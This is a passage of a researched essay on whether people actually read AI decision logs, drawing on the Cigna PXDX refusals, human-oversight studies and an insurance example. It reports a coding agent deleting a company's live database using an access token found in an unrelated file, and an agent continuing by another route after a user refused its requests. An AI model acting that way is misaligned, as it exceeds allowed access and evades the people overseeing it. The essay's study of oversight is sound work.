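In the second case, people signed off on a computer's output. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PXDX, a system the US health insurer Cigna used to check each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses for which the company accepted it. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals. Internal documents showed that they had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

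In this case, journalists read the records about a year after the refusals. ProPublica's article does not explain what first led them to the documents. It follows Nick van Terheyden, a physician who fought Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Few patients persist that far, and Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal.

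The article describes monthly scorecards of how quickly each doctor cleared PXDX cases, but not a timestamp for each claim. A former Cigna doctor recalled approving 50 refusals in ten seconds. The scorecard averages are good evidence about the process, but they cannot show how long a doctor spent on van Terheyden's claim. To show that, the software would have to log when the doctor opened each file, and even those times would be hard to interpret when doctors approve refusals in batches.

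In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients, Cigna called the figure inaccurate and said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a refusal. The dispute is partly about what a review has to include. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but a doctor might confirm in a few seconds that a code is not on a list. The speed is therefore strong evidence that the review was shallow, but only weak evidence that any particular refusal was wrong.

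The court dismissed one of the patients' claims and let two others proceed, one for breach of fiduciary duty and one under California's unfair competition law. Investigating through a court takes much longer than reading a scorecard. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and witnesses were still giving evidence.

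### The database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he alerted the hosting provider, Railway, within ten minutes. He published a reconstruction about 30 hours after the deletion.

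According to Crane, the agent was working in a test environment when a login credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, found an access token in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single deletion command. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the same command and confirms that the token gave access to the customer's entire account.

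Both accounts were necessary because each party could see only part of what had happened. Believing that the deletion had destroyed the recent backups, Crane restored a three-month-old copy. Railway also kept separate disaster backups and later recovered the data. The accounts still differ on one point. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the process did not make the choice obvious.

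Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane treats this reply as testimony, "the agent on the record, in writing". But the agent wrote it after the event, in answer to a question that presupposed a fault, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* doubts that any real understanding lay behind it. The command is much better evidence than this self-report. To test the explanation, an investigator would have to restore the agent's situation before the deletion, tell it plainly that the volume held live data, and see whether it still sent the command.

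A later step is sometimes a better place for a repair than the earliest error. The agent decided to delete before it issued the command, but Railway cannot control what every customer's agent decides, so it changed its own system. Deletions through this route now take effect only after 48 hours. Railway might have made this change sooner. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the same deletion command worked immediately and permanently, without the grace period that the dashboard offered.

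### Limits of replay and of the record

An exact replay may be impossible even when the supplier still offers the old model. Shah notes that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. One reason is that rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that keeps four digits calculates 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 1000 if it works from left to right, but as 1001 if it adds the two small numbers first. The order of a hosted model's calculations can depend on how many other requests the supplier is processing, and a tiny difference in the result can change which word the model chooses. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine, with a fixed starting point for its random numbers, did replay exactly.

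The software around the model can also make a replay differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of an agent test in which tools fail at random, then restored them and continued each run with a fixed script instead of a language model. The restored states had the same hashes as the originals, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the tools failed at different moments. When the researchers restored that position too, all 24 continuations matched.

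Copies restored from the same saved state had always agreed with one another, so comparing reruns only with other reruns would have hidden the problem. But the final result was the same in all 24 states. An insurer that wants to know whether a claim ends in payment or refusal often doesn't need an exact replay, as long as its reruns refuse claims about as often as the live system did. It can check this by rerunning 200 logged claims unchanged. If the live system refused 30 and the reruns refuse 29, the reconstruction is probably adequate, but if the reruns refuse only 12, the reconstruction is missing something.

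Replaying a decision cannot supply facts that the organisation never had. In 15% of the reversals that the Michigan agency broke down by reason, it had contacted the claimant and obtained information that was unavailable before. An investigator should therefore talk to the person affected as well as read the log.

In another 7.5%, the information was on file but had arrived after the decision. Such a decision can be wrong and still have been reasonable at the time, so the investigator should judge whether it was wrong and whether it was reasonable separately. Hindsight makes that difficult, because anyone who already knows about the split pipe joint will spot "text of 1 page" in entry 4 immediately and may blame a handler who had no reason to look for it. A colleague who reads the record without knowing the outcome can judge more fairly how visible the error was.

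Some errors leave no evidence in the log, and some kinds leave it less often than others. In the benchmark data, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could identify when the harmful content first reached the agent in 97% of cases where it came through a service's reply, but in only 69% where it came through local files, memory or tool descriptions. A count based on those logs would therefore understate cases of the second kind. The insurer's missing page could be detected from the two page counts. But if the document reader had returned both pages and changed "yesterday evening" to "last year", every entry would look normal, and only a comparison with the plumber's original report would reveal the mistake.

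## Measuring whether anyone reads the log

The insurer can find out whether anyone reads the log by counting at five points between making a record and correcting a decision. The log's size doesn't show this, and most decisions never lead to an appeal that prompts someone to open the record.

| Measure | How to count it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Records available | Pick 100 random claims each month and try to open the complete record from a handler's or claimant's own account. | A developer's account may open records that a handler's account cannot. |
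| Opened | Log who opened which record, when, and whether they clicked on it or the screen displayed it unasked. | If the record panel opens by itself, every claim counts as opened. |
| Read for long enough | Log how long the record stays in the active window while the reader scrolls or types, and which entries the reader expands. | A handler who takes a phone call with the record on screen looks like a careful reader. |
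| Error noticed | Place known errors among real claims and count how many the readers report. | The errors may be too obvious or too obscure, or the readers may guess which claims are tests. |
| Action taken | Log changed recommendations, referrals and corrected payments, with the reason for each. | A handler may overturn a decision that was right. |

### Setting up the counts

The open rate is the share of available records that someone opens. The insurer should calculate it separately for handlers, claimants and auditors, and leave out bulk exports. If an auditor's script copies 600 records into a spreadsheet, the software may log 600 openings, or 3% of the month's claims, although nobody has read them.

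The insurer needs a threshold for reading time, and can find one by asking a few experienced handlers to look for a planted fault in 20 records each and noting how quickly the fastest of them succeed. A complete record takes six minutes to read, but a handler who compares only the page counts in entries 1 and 4 could spot the missing page in 20 seconds. With a six-minute threshold, the insurer would wrongly class that handler as careless. Any threshold is better for ruling out reading than for proving it. The handler who approved the refusal in 11 seconds without opening the record certainly did not read it, but a handler who kept a record on the screen for six minutes may not have read it either.

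Noticing errors is the hardest step to measure, because the insurer does not know which of its real decisions are wrong. It can test reviewers by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. For example, it could copy a closed claim, remove page 2 from the document reader's result, let the agent recommend refusal, and send the case to a handler as if it were new. The software must then stop the letter from reaching a real claimant. The detection rate is the share of wrong decisions that readers recognise after looking at the record. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar test of people supervising a coding agent, in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands.

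If handlers open 3% of records, 100 seeded claims in their ordinary work will produce about three openings, far too few to show how well they read. The insurer could instead tell a group of handlers to open and check 100 seeded records. If they find 40, the detection rate is probably between 30% and 50%. They would probably find fewer in ordinary work, because in the test they know they are expected to read.

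A handler who notices an error may still approve the refusal, so the insurer has to compare the errors that handlers report with what happened to those claims afterwards.

### From 400 wrong decisions to two corrections

Suppose people open 3% of the insurer's 20,000 monthly records, spend long enough on 40% of those to read them, and notice 40% of the errors in the records they read. As before, 2% of all decisions are wrong.

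- Opened: 3% of 20,000 = 600 records.
- Read for long enough: 40% of 600 = 240 records.
- Wrong decisions among those: 2% of 240 = 4.8.
- Errors noticed: 40% of 4.8 = 1.9.

The insurer catches about two of its 400 wrong decisions if readers act on every error they notice, and about one if they act on half. The 240 readings take 24 hours, or about 12 hours for each error noticed.

Better reading would not help much. Even if readers noticed every error in the records they opened, the insurer would catch only 12 of the 400 wrong decisions, because the other 388 would be in records nobody had opened. If people opened every record but read no better than before, they would catch 64 errors in 800 hours, which is still about 12 hours per error.

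The result changes much more when the people who open records are the ones most likely to find an error there. Suppose that the insurer gives claimants access to their own records, that it refuses 3,000 of the 20,000 claims, and that 300 of the 400 wrong decisions are refusals. The number of openings stays at 600, but now only refused claimants open records:

| | Openings spread evenly over all claims | Only refused claimants open records | Only refused claimants, and the wrongly refused are three times as likely to open |
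|---|---|---|---|
| Records opened | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong decisions among them | 12 | 60 | 150 |
| Wrong decisions read for long enough | 4.8 | 24 | 60 |
| Errors noticed | 1.9 | 9.6 | 24 |

The open rate is 3% in every column, yet the insurer catches anything from two errors to 24. A monthly report containing only the open rate would not show this difference. Claimants may also notice more or fewer than the assumed 40% of errors. The claimant with the ruined floor knows that her plumber wrote two pages, but she may not understand what "Tool call: document reader" means. Refused claimants will not find the 100 wrong payments, however carefully they read.

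To see which column it resembles, the insurer needs the open rate among wrong decisions, which takes time to measure. If experienced handlers re-decided 1,000 random claims, they would find about 20 wrong decisions, and at an open rate of 3%, probably no more than one of those records would already have been opened. Successful appeals supply more cases, but people who have looked at their record may be more likely to appeal, so the open rate among appeals will tend to be too high.

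### The instruction that 87% missed

Laboratory studies can measure what people read and notice more closely than an insurer can. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to study how the presentation of AI explanations affects trust, and found that many participants hardly looked at the explanations.

Participants saw data on 15 university students, such as grades, tuition debts and family background, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. They first made a prediction on their own, then saw an AI's suggestion, then made a final prediction. The analysis covers 283 people paid through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants. 72 of them saw only the suggestion. The other 211 also saw which facts had counted for and against it, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

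The researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling participants to pick the incorrect answer. Only the 137 people with bar charts or texts had this test, and 87% of them failed it, so about 18 people passed. Participants also spent less than 5 seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. The researchers' immediate reaction was that almost nobody had taken the tasks seriously. If so, the people who clicked through fastest should have made the most mistakes, but they did not:

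| Time between seeing the suggestion and making the final choice | Correct final choices |
|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 66.8% |

Spillner and colleagues concluded that people skip the details when a task is easy and the suggestion does not surprise them. Their timings support this, since participants took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. The hidden instruction happened to be in the easiest of the 15 tasks. Everyone who saw it had already chosen the right answer, and the AI had agreed.

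That makes 87% a poor estimate of how many people would miss an error in a doubtful case. The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. The failures may also include people who read the instruction but ignored it because it asked for a plainly wrong answer. The timings are more reliable because they do not depend on the hidden test, though a few seconds may be enough to take in some coloured highlighting.

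The table also doesn't show that reading is useless. People probably spent longer on the harder cases, which would lower the accuracy of slow choices however well they read. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 tasks, so a participant who accepted every suggestion unread would have scored 73%, while the real participants scored 72.3%. Accuracy can't separate readers from non-readers here, and it would be even less useful at the insurer, where a handler who approves everything is right 98% of the time.

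The study contains a better measure, the gap between how often participants followed right suggestions and how often they followed wrong ones. Participants switched to the right answer 48% of the time when the AI contradicted an incorrect first choice, and to the wrong answer 34% of the time when it contradicted a correct one. Careful reading should make this gap wide. But it nearly vanished among people with no experience of AI who saw the text explanations, who followed right suggestions 76.7% of the time and wrong ones 73.3%. Yet the texts held participants' attention longest, about four times as long as a suggestion with no explanation. These people had apparently spent more time on the explanations and become easier to persuade, without getting much better at telling good advice from bad.

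The insurer could copy this measure. For a random sample of claims, handlers would enter their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. The insurer would then have someone re-examine the original documents to see which changes of mind were improvements.

It is hard to judge how far the percentages apply to an insurer. The participants were 28 years old on average, none had professional expertise in student support, and no real student depended on their answers. A refused claimant has far more reason to read, and even a claims handler has more at stake than the participants did.

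### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Data from a product in daily use avoid the problem of relying on volunteers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asked for permission before each action, but users could switch on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

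Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, so the earlier trend is not clear evidence of growing neglect. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. The reasons for interrupting partly fit this account. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much.

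The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* makes less of the same figures, observing that experienced users do not intervene much more often than new users. The significance of the four-percentage-point difference depends on how often the agent needed stopping, which neither figure shows. If the agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of turns for both groups, new users could have stopped at most half of the mistakes and experienced users up to 90%, which would mean experienced users direct their attention much better. But if experienced users set harder tasks and the agent makes a serious mistake in 30% of their turns, they could have stopped at most 30% of the mistakes, and would be missing more than new users do.

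Anthropic says harder tasks might explain the extra interruptions, and accepts that the default settings pushed new users towards approving each step. Heavy users may also have been more confident than others from the start. The comparison includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day.

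The rise in interruptions counts against the idea that experienced users simply stop watching, but it doesn't show whether they catch a larger or smaller share of the mistakes. To find out, Anthropic would need to compare how many seeded errors new and experienced users catch in their own work, or check who had been watching when errors discovered later were made. The study also does not measure whether anyone opened the trace after the agent had finished. A user can interrupt after only a glance at the screen, or auto-approve every step and still test the finished code thoroughly.

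That last possibility matters less for insurance, because a claims handler cannot test a refusal by running it. Anthropic notes that people can test software before they release it, but that checking work in some other fields takes as much expertise as doing it. The auto-approval figures have also quickly become outdated. Since August 2026, an automated check of each action has been the default on several of Anthropic's plans, so a lack of manual approvals there no longer shows that the user chose to do without them.

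A count of human involvement can easily come out too high. In the February study, Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Staff who checked the classifications found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, for example because the agent was processing a message that a person had written. The insurer would make the same mistake if it assumed that a person had reviewed every claim with a handler's name on it.

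### Comparisons from outside AI

There is very little published data on how often people open the decision logs of deployed AI systems. Spillner and colleagues timed paid participants, Anthropic counted approvals and interruptions, and ProPublica reported an average time per refusal at Cigna, but none of them measured the share of decision records that handlers or claimants open. A company that logs openings can easily calculate that share, but a low one would be embarrassing to publish.

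Measured readership figures exist for other documents that people can choose to open. These figures come from outside AI, so they give the insurer only a rough idea of what to expect.

The lowest are for software licences. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement. In a 2009 working paper with a smaller set of companies, Bakos and colleagues describe how they counted. They used browsing data from January 2007, treated a licence as opened if it stayed on screen for more than one second, and tried three definitions of a shopping visit:

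| What counts as a shopping visit | Visits to retailers | Licence opened | Open rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two pages viewed | 120,545 | 55 | 0.05% |
| At least five pages viewed | 67,769 | 50 | 0.07% |
| Shopper began to pay | 5,509 | 5 | 0.09% |

The stricter definitions count fewer readers but nearly double the open rate. When the researchers merged each person's visits over the month, the highest rate was 0.17%. The insurer also has to choose a definition, since openings per claim, per claimant and per refused claimant are different numbers. It has to keep to one definition to compare months.

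Few of those who opened a licence can have read it. Half of them spent 29 seconds or less on it, and the licences averaged 2,277 words. American adults read 250 to 300 words a minute, according to Bakos and colleagues, so 29 seconds is enough to read about 6% of an average licence.

By contrast, in a survey cited by Bakos and colleagues, 60% of 147 students claimed to read at least parts of a standard contract or to skim it before agreeing. The students and the shoppers were different people, but such a large gap is a good reason not to measure reading by asking handlers whether they read the log.

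*The No-Reading Problem* (2014) describes a hidden test that the software company PC Pitstop ran on its own customers. The company put a clause in its licence offering a possible reward to users who read it and got in touch. Four months passed before somebody claimed the $1,000. The delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because calculating a response rate requires knowing how many people accepted the licence in those months. Some may also have read the clause and not believed it.

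Health records are a closer comparison because some countries let patients see a log of who has looked at their data. Sääskilahti, Ahonen and Timonen (2021), in *Pharmacy Customers’ Experiences of Use, Usability, and Satisfaction*, surveyed customers of 18 Finnish pharmacies about My Kanta, the national patient portal. Of the portal users who answered the question, 55.7% said they had looked up where staff had viewed or processed their data.

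That figure is surprisingly high, but there are several reasons to discount it. Respondents answered from memory, and anyone who had looked once in several years counted as a yes. Only 35% of the questionnaires came back, and the respondents' average age was 62. In the same survey, 61.5% of users did not know whether it was easy to see who had viewed their prescriptions, and 38.0% did not know this about their other health information. Many of them had therefore probably never tried to check, at least for prescriptions.

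Counts from the portals' own software would be more reliable, but they are hard to find. Denmark, Estonia and Australia also let citizens read the access log, yet *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* (Nøhr, Parv and colleagues, 2017) could not provide data on what people looked up in any of the three.

Software has counted how many patients open their doctors' notes, though these are not access logs. According to *Insights and Trends in Open Note Access*, 4,615 of 35,273 people registered with a US patient portal (13.1%) opened outpatient notes between November 2021 and December 2022. The total includes people registered as inpatients, some of whom may have had no outpatient notes, so the rate among people who had them was probably higher. In a Swedish survey, *To read or not to read*, 77% of primary care patients who knew about their online records said they had read them. The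 studies differ in country, population and type of record, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the Swedish patients exaggerated.

The invented insurer would have 600 openings by refused claimants only if one in five of them opened the record. That rate is more than 100 times the highest rate for software licences, but only about 1.5 times the 13.1% for doctors' notes. A refused claimant has lost money and may suspect a mistake, so the health figures are probably the better guide. A month of the insurer's own data on openings would be a better guide than either.

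## Finding out why people do not read

Even if the insurer's counts confirm that people open only 3% of decision records, the insurer still won't know why, and a remedy for one cause can be useless against another. For example, plainer language won't help handlers who have no power to reverse a refusal. If people can't follow the records, a bonus for reporting errors won't make them able to.

At least four explanations are plausible. The insurer can test them by changing one thing at a time:

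| Explanation | What to change | What should follow if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reading is not worth the time. | Pay handlers a bonus for each real error they report. | They open more records, especially where errors are likely. |
| Repeated success has dulled attention. | Show handlers an error that the agent made that morning. | They read more closely for a while, then slip back. |
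| The reader cannot act on what the record shows. | Let handlers reverse a refusal without asking a supervisor. | They open more records, although neither the record nor the pay has changed. |
| The record is unreadable. | Give some readers a clearer version of the same record. | They find more seeded errors in the same reading time. |

People may not know, or not admit, why they skip a check, so a change in what they do is better evidence than what they say. Asking them would be easier, though. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking AI output, 24% said they did so rarely or never. Some said the task was unimportant or the AI had proved reliable, and others said checking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time.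 None of the reported reasons was a lack of power to act, but these people could discard a bad answer, which someone whose claim was refused cannot do.

### When reading pays

Someone who considers only their own gain should read a record if:

**chance the decision is wrong × chance that reading reveals the error × chance that a challenge succeeds × loss > cost of reading**

With a 2% chance of error, a 40% chance of noticing it, a 50% chance of a successful challenge and €500 at stake, the expected gain from reading the record is 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.5 × €500 = €2. Reading takes six minutes, which at €20 an hour also costs €2. The reader gains nothing overall, so not reading it is a reasonable choice.

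Reading is worth more after a refusal. In the invented figures, 300 of the 3,000 refusals are wrong, which raises the chance of error to 10% and the gain to €10. If a refused claimant has some reason to suspect an error, the chance might be 20% and the gain €20, ten times the cost. The claimant with the ruined floor has €1,840 at stake, so her gain would be €73.60. But she doesn't know these figures, and a confidently worded letter may lead her to think there is almost no chance of error.

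The handler has less incentive to read the log. A handler who finds the error saves the claimant €1,840 and costs the insurer the same amount. Unless the insurer rewards accuracy, the handler gains little by spending the six minutes, and the queue gets longer.

The inequality simplifies an idea that Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested on 731 people in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI, and the researchers measured overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. In harder ones, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, they reduced it. Making explanations easier to check and paying more for correct answers also reduced it. People evidently adjust their effort to the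 difficulty of the task and the reward, at least when they can see both.

High stakes do not guarantee that people will read, though. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), earlier studies found that only 10–28% of people clicked the source links an AI system gave them, and that the rate was about 7% even for health questions. But the health questions may have felt less serious than they sound, because study participants probably lose nothing by getting an answer wrong.

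The inequality also leaves out partial reading. Comparing the page counts in entries 1 and 4 takes 20 seconds, which costs about 11 cents. If that check reveals only one error in ten, the expected gain in the average claim is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 × €500 = 50 cents, more than four times the cost. Skimming can therefore be worthwhile when a full reading is not, provided the reader knows where to look.

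Its most serious omission is the benefit to other people. Suppose one wrong decision in ten comes from a fault that has also affected 50 other claims, and a successful challenge leads the insurer to correct them all. Each reading then brings other claimants an expected 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 50 × €500 = €10. The reader still gains only €2, so a sensible person will leave the record unread even though reading it would be worth €12 in total. The €10 applies only to the first discovery of a fault, because a tenth reader who reports the same fault adds almost nothing.

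### Attention after repeated success

Someone who has watched an agent succeed many times has good reason to expect fewer errors. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a chance from experience, adds one imaginary error and one imaginary success to the real cases:

**chance of an error next time = (errors seen + 1) ÷ (cases seen + 2)**

After ten correct recommendations and no errors, a new handler would estimate the chance of an error at 1/12, or about 8%. After 48, the estimate falls to 1/50, or 2%. At that point, six minutes of reading is no longer worth the cost in the €500 example, so a handler could reasonably stop reading.

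But the accuracy of the estimate depends on how many of the errors the handler sees. Out of 1,000 approvals, about 20 are wrong. If one in 20 of the people affected appeals, the handler hears of only one error and may conclude that the agent is wrong once in 1,000 claims.

Attention may also fall without any such reasoning, and some of the evidence comes from coding agents' permission prompts. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure proves little by itself, since careful readers would approve just as many if 97% of the commands were safe. The company's test with planted dangerous commands is more informative. Testers detected 13.6% of them overall, but their detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

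Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with its own automated check, so it stood to benefit if human review looked weak. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage their own projects. That might explain why they caught so few, but not why the rate fell during a session. Tiredness could explain the fall just as well as repeated success. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers.

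An insurer could give handlers an hour's break to find out whether they stop reading the logs because they are tired or because the recommendations keep being correct. Tired handlers should become attentive again after the break, but handlers lulled by a run of correct recommendations should stay inattentive until they see an error.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested the effect of a visible error. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made the automated checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants corrected 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result.

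Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Laplace's rule does not easily explain such a drop. Under that rule, someone who had seen only the failure would put the chance of another error at 2/3, and one correct task would lower it only to 1/2. If the result holds, a single success was enough to end the attention that the failure had prompted.

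The result of the smaller comparison may not hold, because its 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Across all task orders, participants did about as well on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). Self-reports are consistent with the smaller comparison. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 33.6% of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts said they had become less careful over time.

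### Why people read plans

Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. They are unlikely to reject that many plans without reading at least some of them, so a general unwillingness to read can't explain the low rate for prompts.

Readability is one likely reason for the difference. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while a raw command on a single line gives the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found 31 in which approval prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, users had let the agent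 act without asking, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Unreadable records can therefore teach users not to read them, and the habit may persist even if the records improve.

Plans and prompts differ in other ways. Users see a plan before the agent has done any work, so rejecting it changes what happens next and wastes little effort. They may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, whereas most commands are routine and give them no reason to object. To isolate the effect of readability, a researcher would have to show users the same dangerous command equally often as code and as a sentence describing its effects.

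### Readers who cannot act

A claimant has little reason to open even a clear record if a challenge has almost no chance of success. In the €500 example, lowering that chance from 50% to 5% reduces the expected gain from €2 to 20 cents.

Direct evidence for this explanation is thin. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent's action log or reasoning while it worked. The researchers suggest this was because the developers gave their agents small tasks that were over quickly. Some developers had also found that correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, which would be another good reason not to watch. One had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. In the interviews by Salerno and colleagues, one developer refused several requests and then saw the agent continue by another route. Anyone who finds that a refusal doesn't stop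 the agent has less reason to read the next request.

People with the power to act do not always read carefully either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes an experiment with 113 people without a software background. Most participants who could set standing rules chose to be asked each time, and then approved most of the actions that went beyond their instructions.

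The insurer can test this explanation with two similar teams of handlers. One keeps the present rule that a supervisor must approve any change, and the other may pay claims of up to €2,000 without approval. If only the second team starts opening records, the approval rule was part of the reason handlers weren't opening them.

### Readers who look and still miss the error

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far participants got with each of the 71 silent defects:

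| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Went beyond the required automated checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

They corrected two more defects by other means. They relied on the automated checks alone in only six tasks, so they seldom failed because they had made no checks of their own. But in 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, which was to add up a member's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example again might not have revealed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero. A claims handler makes the same kind of mistake by rereading the fraud score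 when the error is in the page count.

Participants seldom realised they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The insurer therefore can't identify weak reviews by asking handlers how sure they are. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they dealt with the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time may have gone into fixing it.

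Skill also mattered. Beginners corrected 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often people already used AI agents made no measurable difference. The difference by skill fits the idea that an expert can understand a record that a novice can't. But lack of effort probably played a part too, since one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to check further.

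The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions turned out. They made extra checks in about nine out of ten tasks in both rounds, but in the second they chose more useful checks and understood the results better. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Even so, it would cost the insurer little to try telling handlers which seeded errors they missed. It shouldn't expect the same percentages, because success varied from 8% to 75% across the programming tasks.

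Experienced developers also rely on signs that stand in for a full check. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four such shortcuts, and each has a likely counterpart in a claims office:

| What developers did | What a claims handler might do | Why it fails for the refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan | Read the closing message and assume it is accurate | The message mentions photos that no entry shows the agent opening. |
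| Treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct | Treat a good fraud score as proof that the claim is in order | The fraud check has nothing to do with the missing page. |
| Glanced over the output and summaries | Skim the recommendation | "Text of 1 page" is easy to overlook. |
| Trusted the agent on unfamiliar technology | Trust its reading of a plumber's report | The agent had only half of the report. |

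The developers had understandable reasons for these shortcuts. They found code they had not written harder to follow, and the agents produced a lot of it. After each correction, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed something else. Still, one developer read and approved every line of code that fed into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This suggests that people weigh the effort of reading against the stakes. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and developers now delegate much longer tasks, so the agents' behavior and the shortcuts may have changed.

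A request for a log does not mean somebody will read it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% wanted audit logs or some other lasting record, while 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. The two groups need not overlap, but an organisation that builds a log because its staff asked for one should still count how many of them open it.

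### Surprise as a reason to read

People seem to want an explanation mainly when a system departs from what they expected. Yuan Sun and colleagues tested this with an invented dating site in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (2026). The site told 227 single people in the United States that it normally produced five "top picks", then gave each person two, five or ten. According to the paper's abstract, detailed explanations increased trust and perceived understanding when the site produced more or fewer picks than promised, and concise ones worked better when it produced five. But *To explain or not?*, Penn State's news article about the study, reports that a simple explanation was enough for people who got ten.

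The experiment measured trust and perceived understanding, and neither publication reports how many people opened an explanation. Greater trust also doesn't help when the system is wrong. But other evidence, including the timings recorded by Spillner and colleagues, supports the idea that people check more when something surprises them. In the permission survey, 63.6% of the practitioners said they examined unexpected requests more closely. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew.

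For the refused claim, surprise prompts only the claimant to read. She knows her floor was dry the day before, so the word "gradual" should strike her as odd. The handler sees a common ground for refusal and a well-written message. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for something suspicious may miss errors that are hard to spot, and the missing page is one such error.

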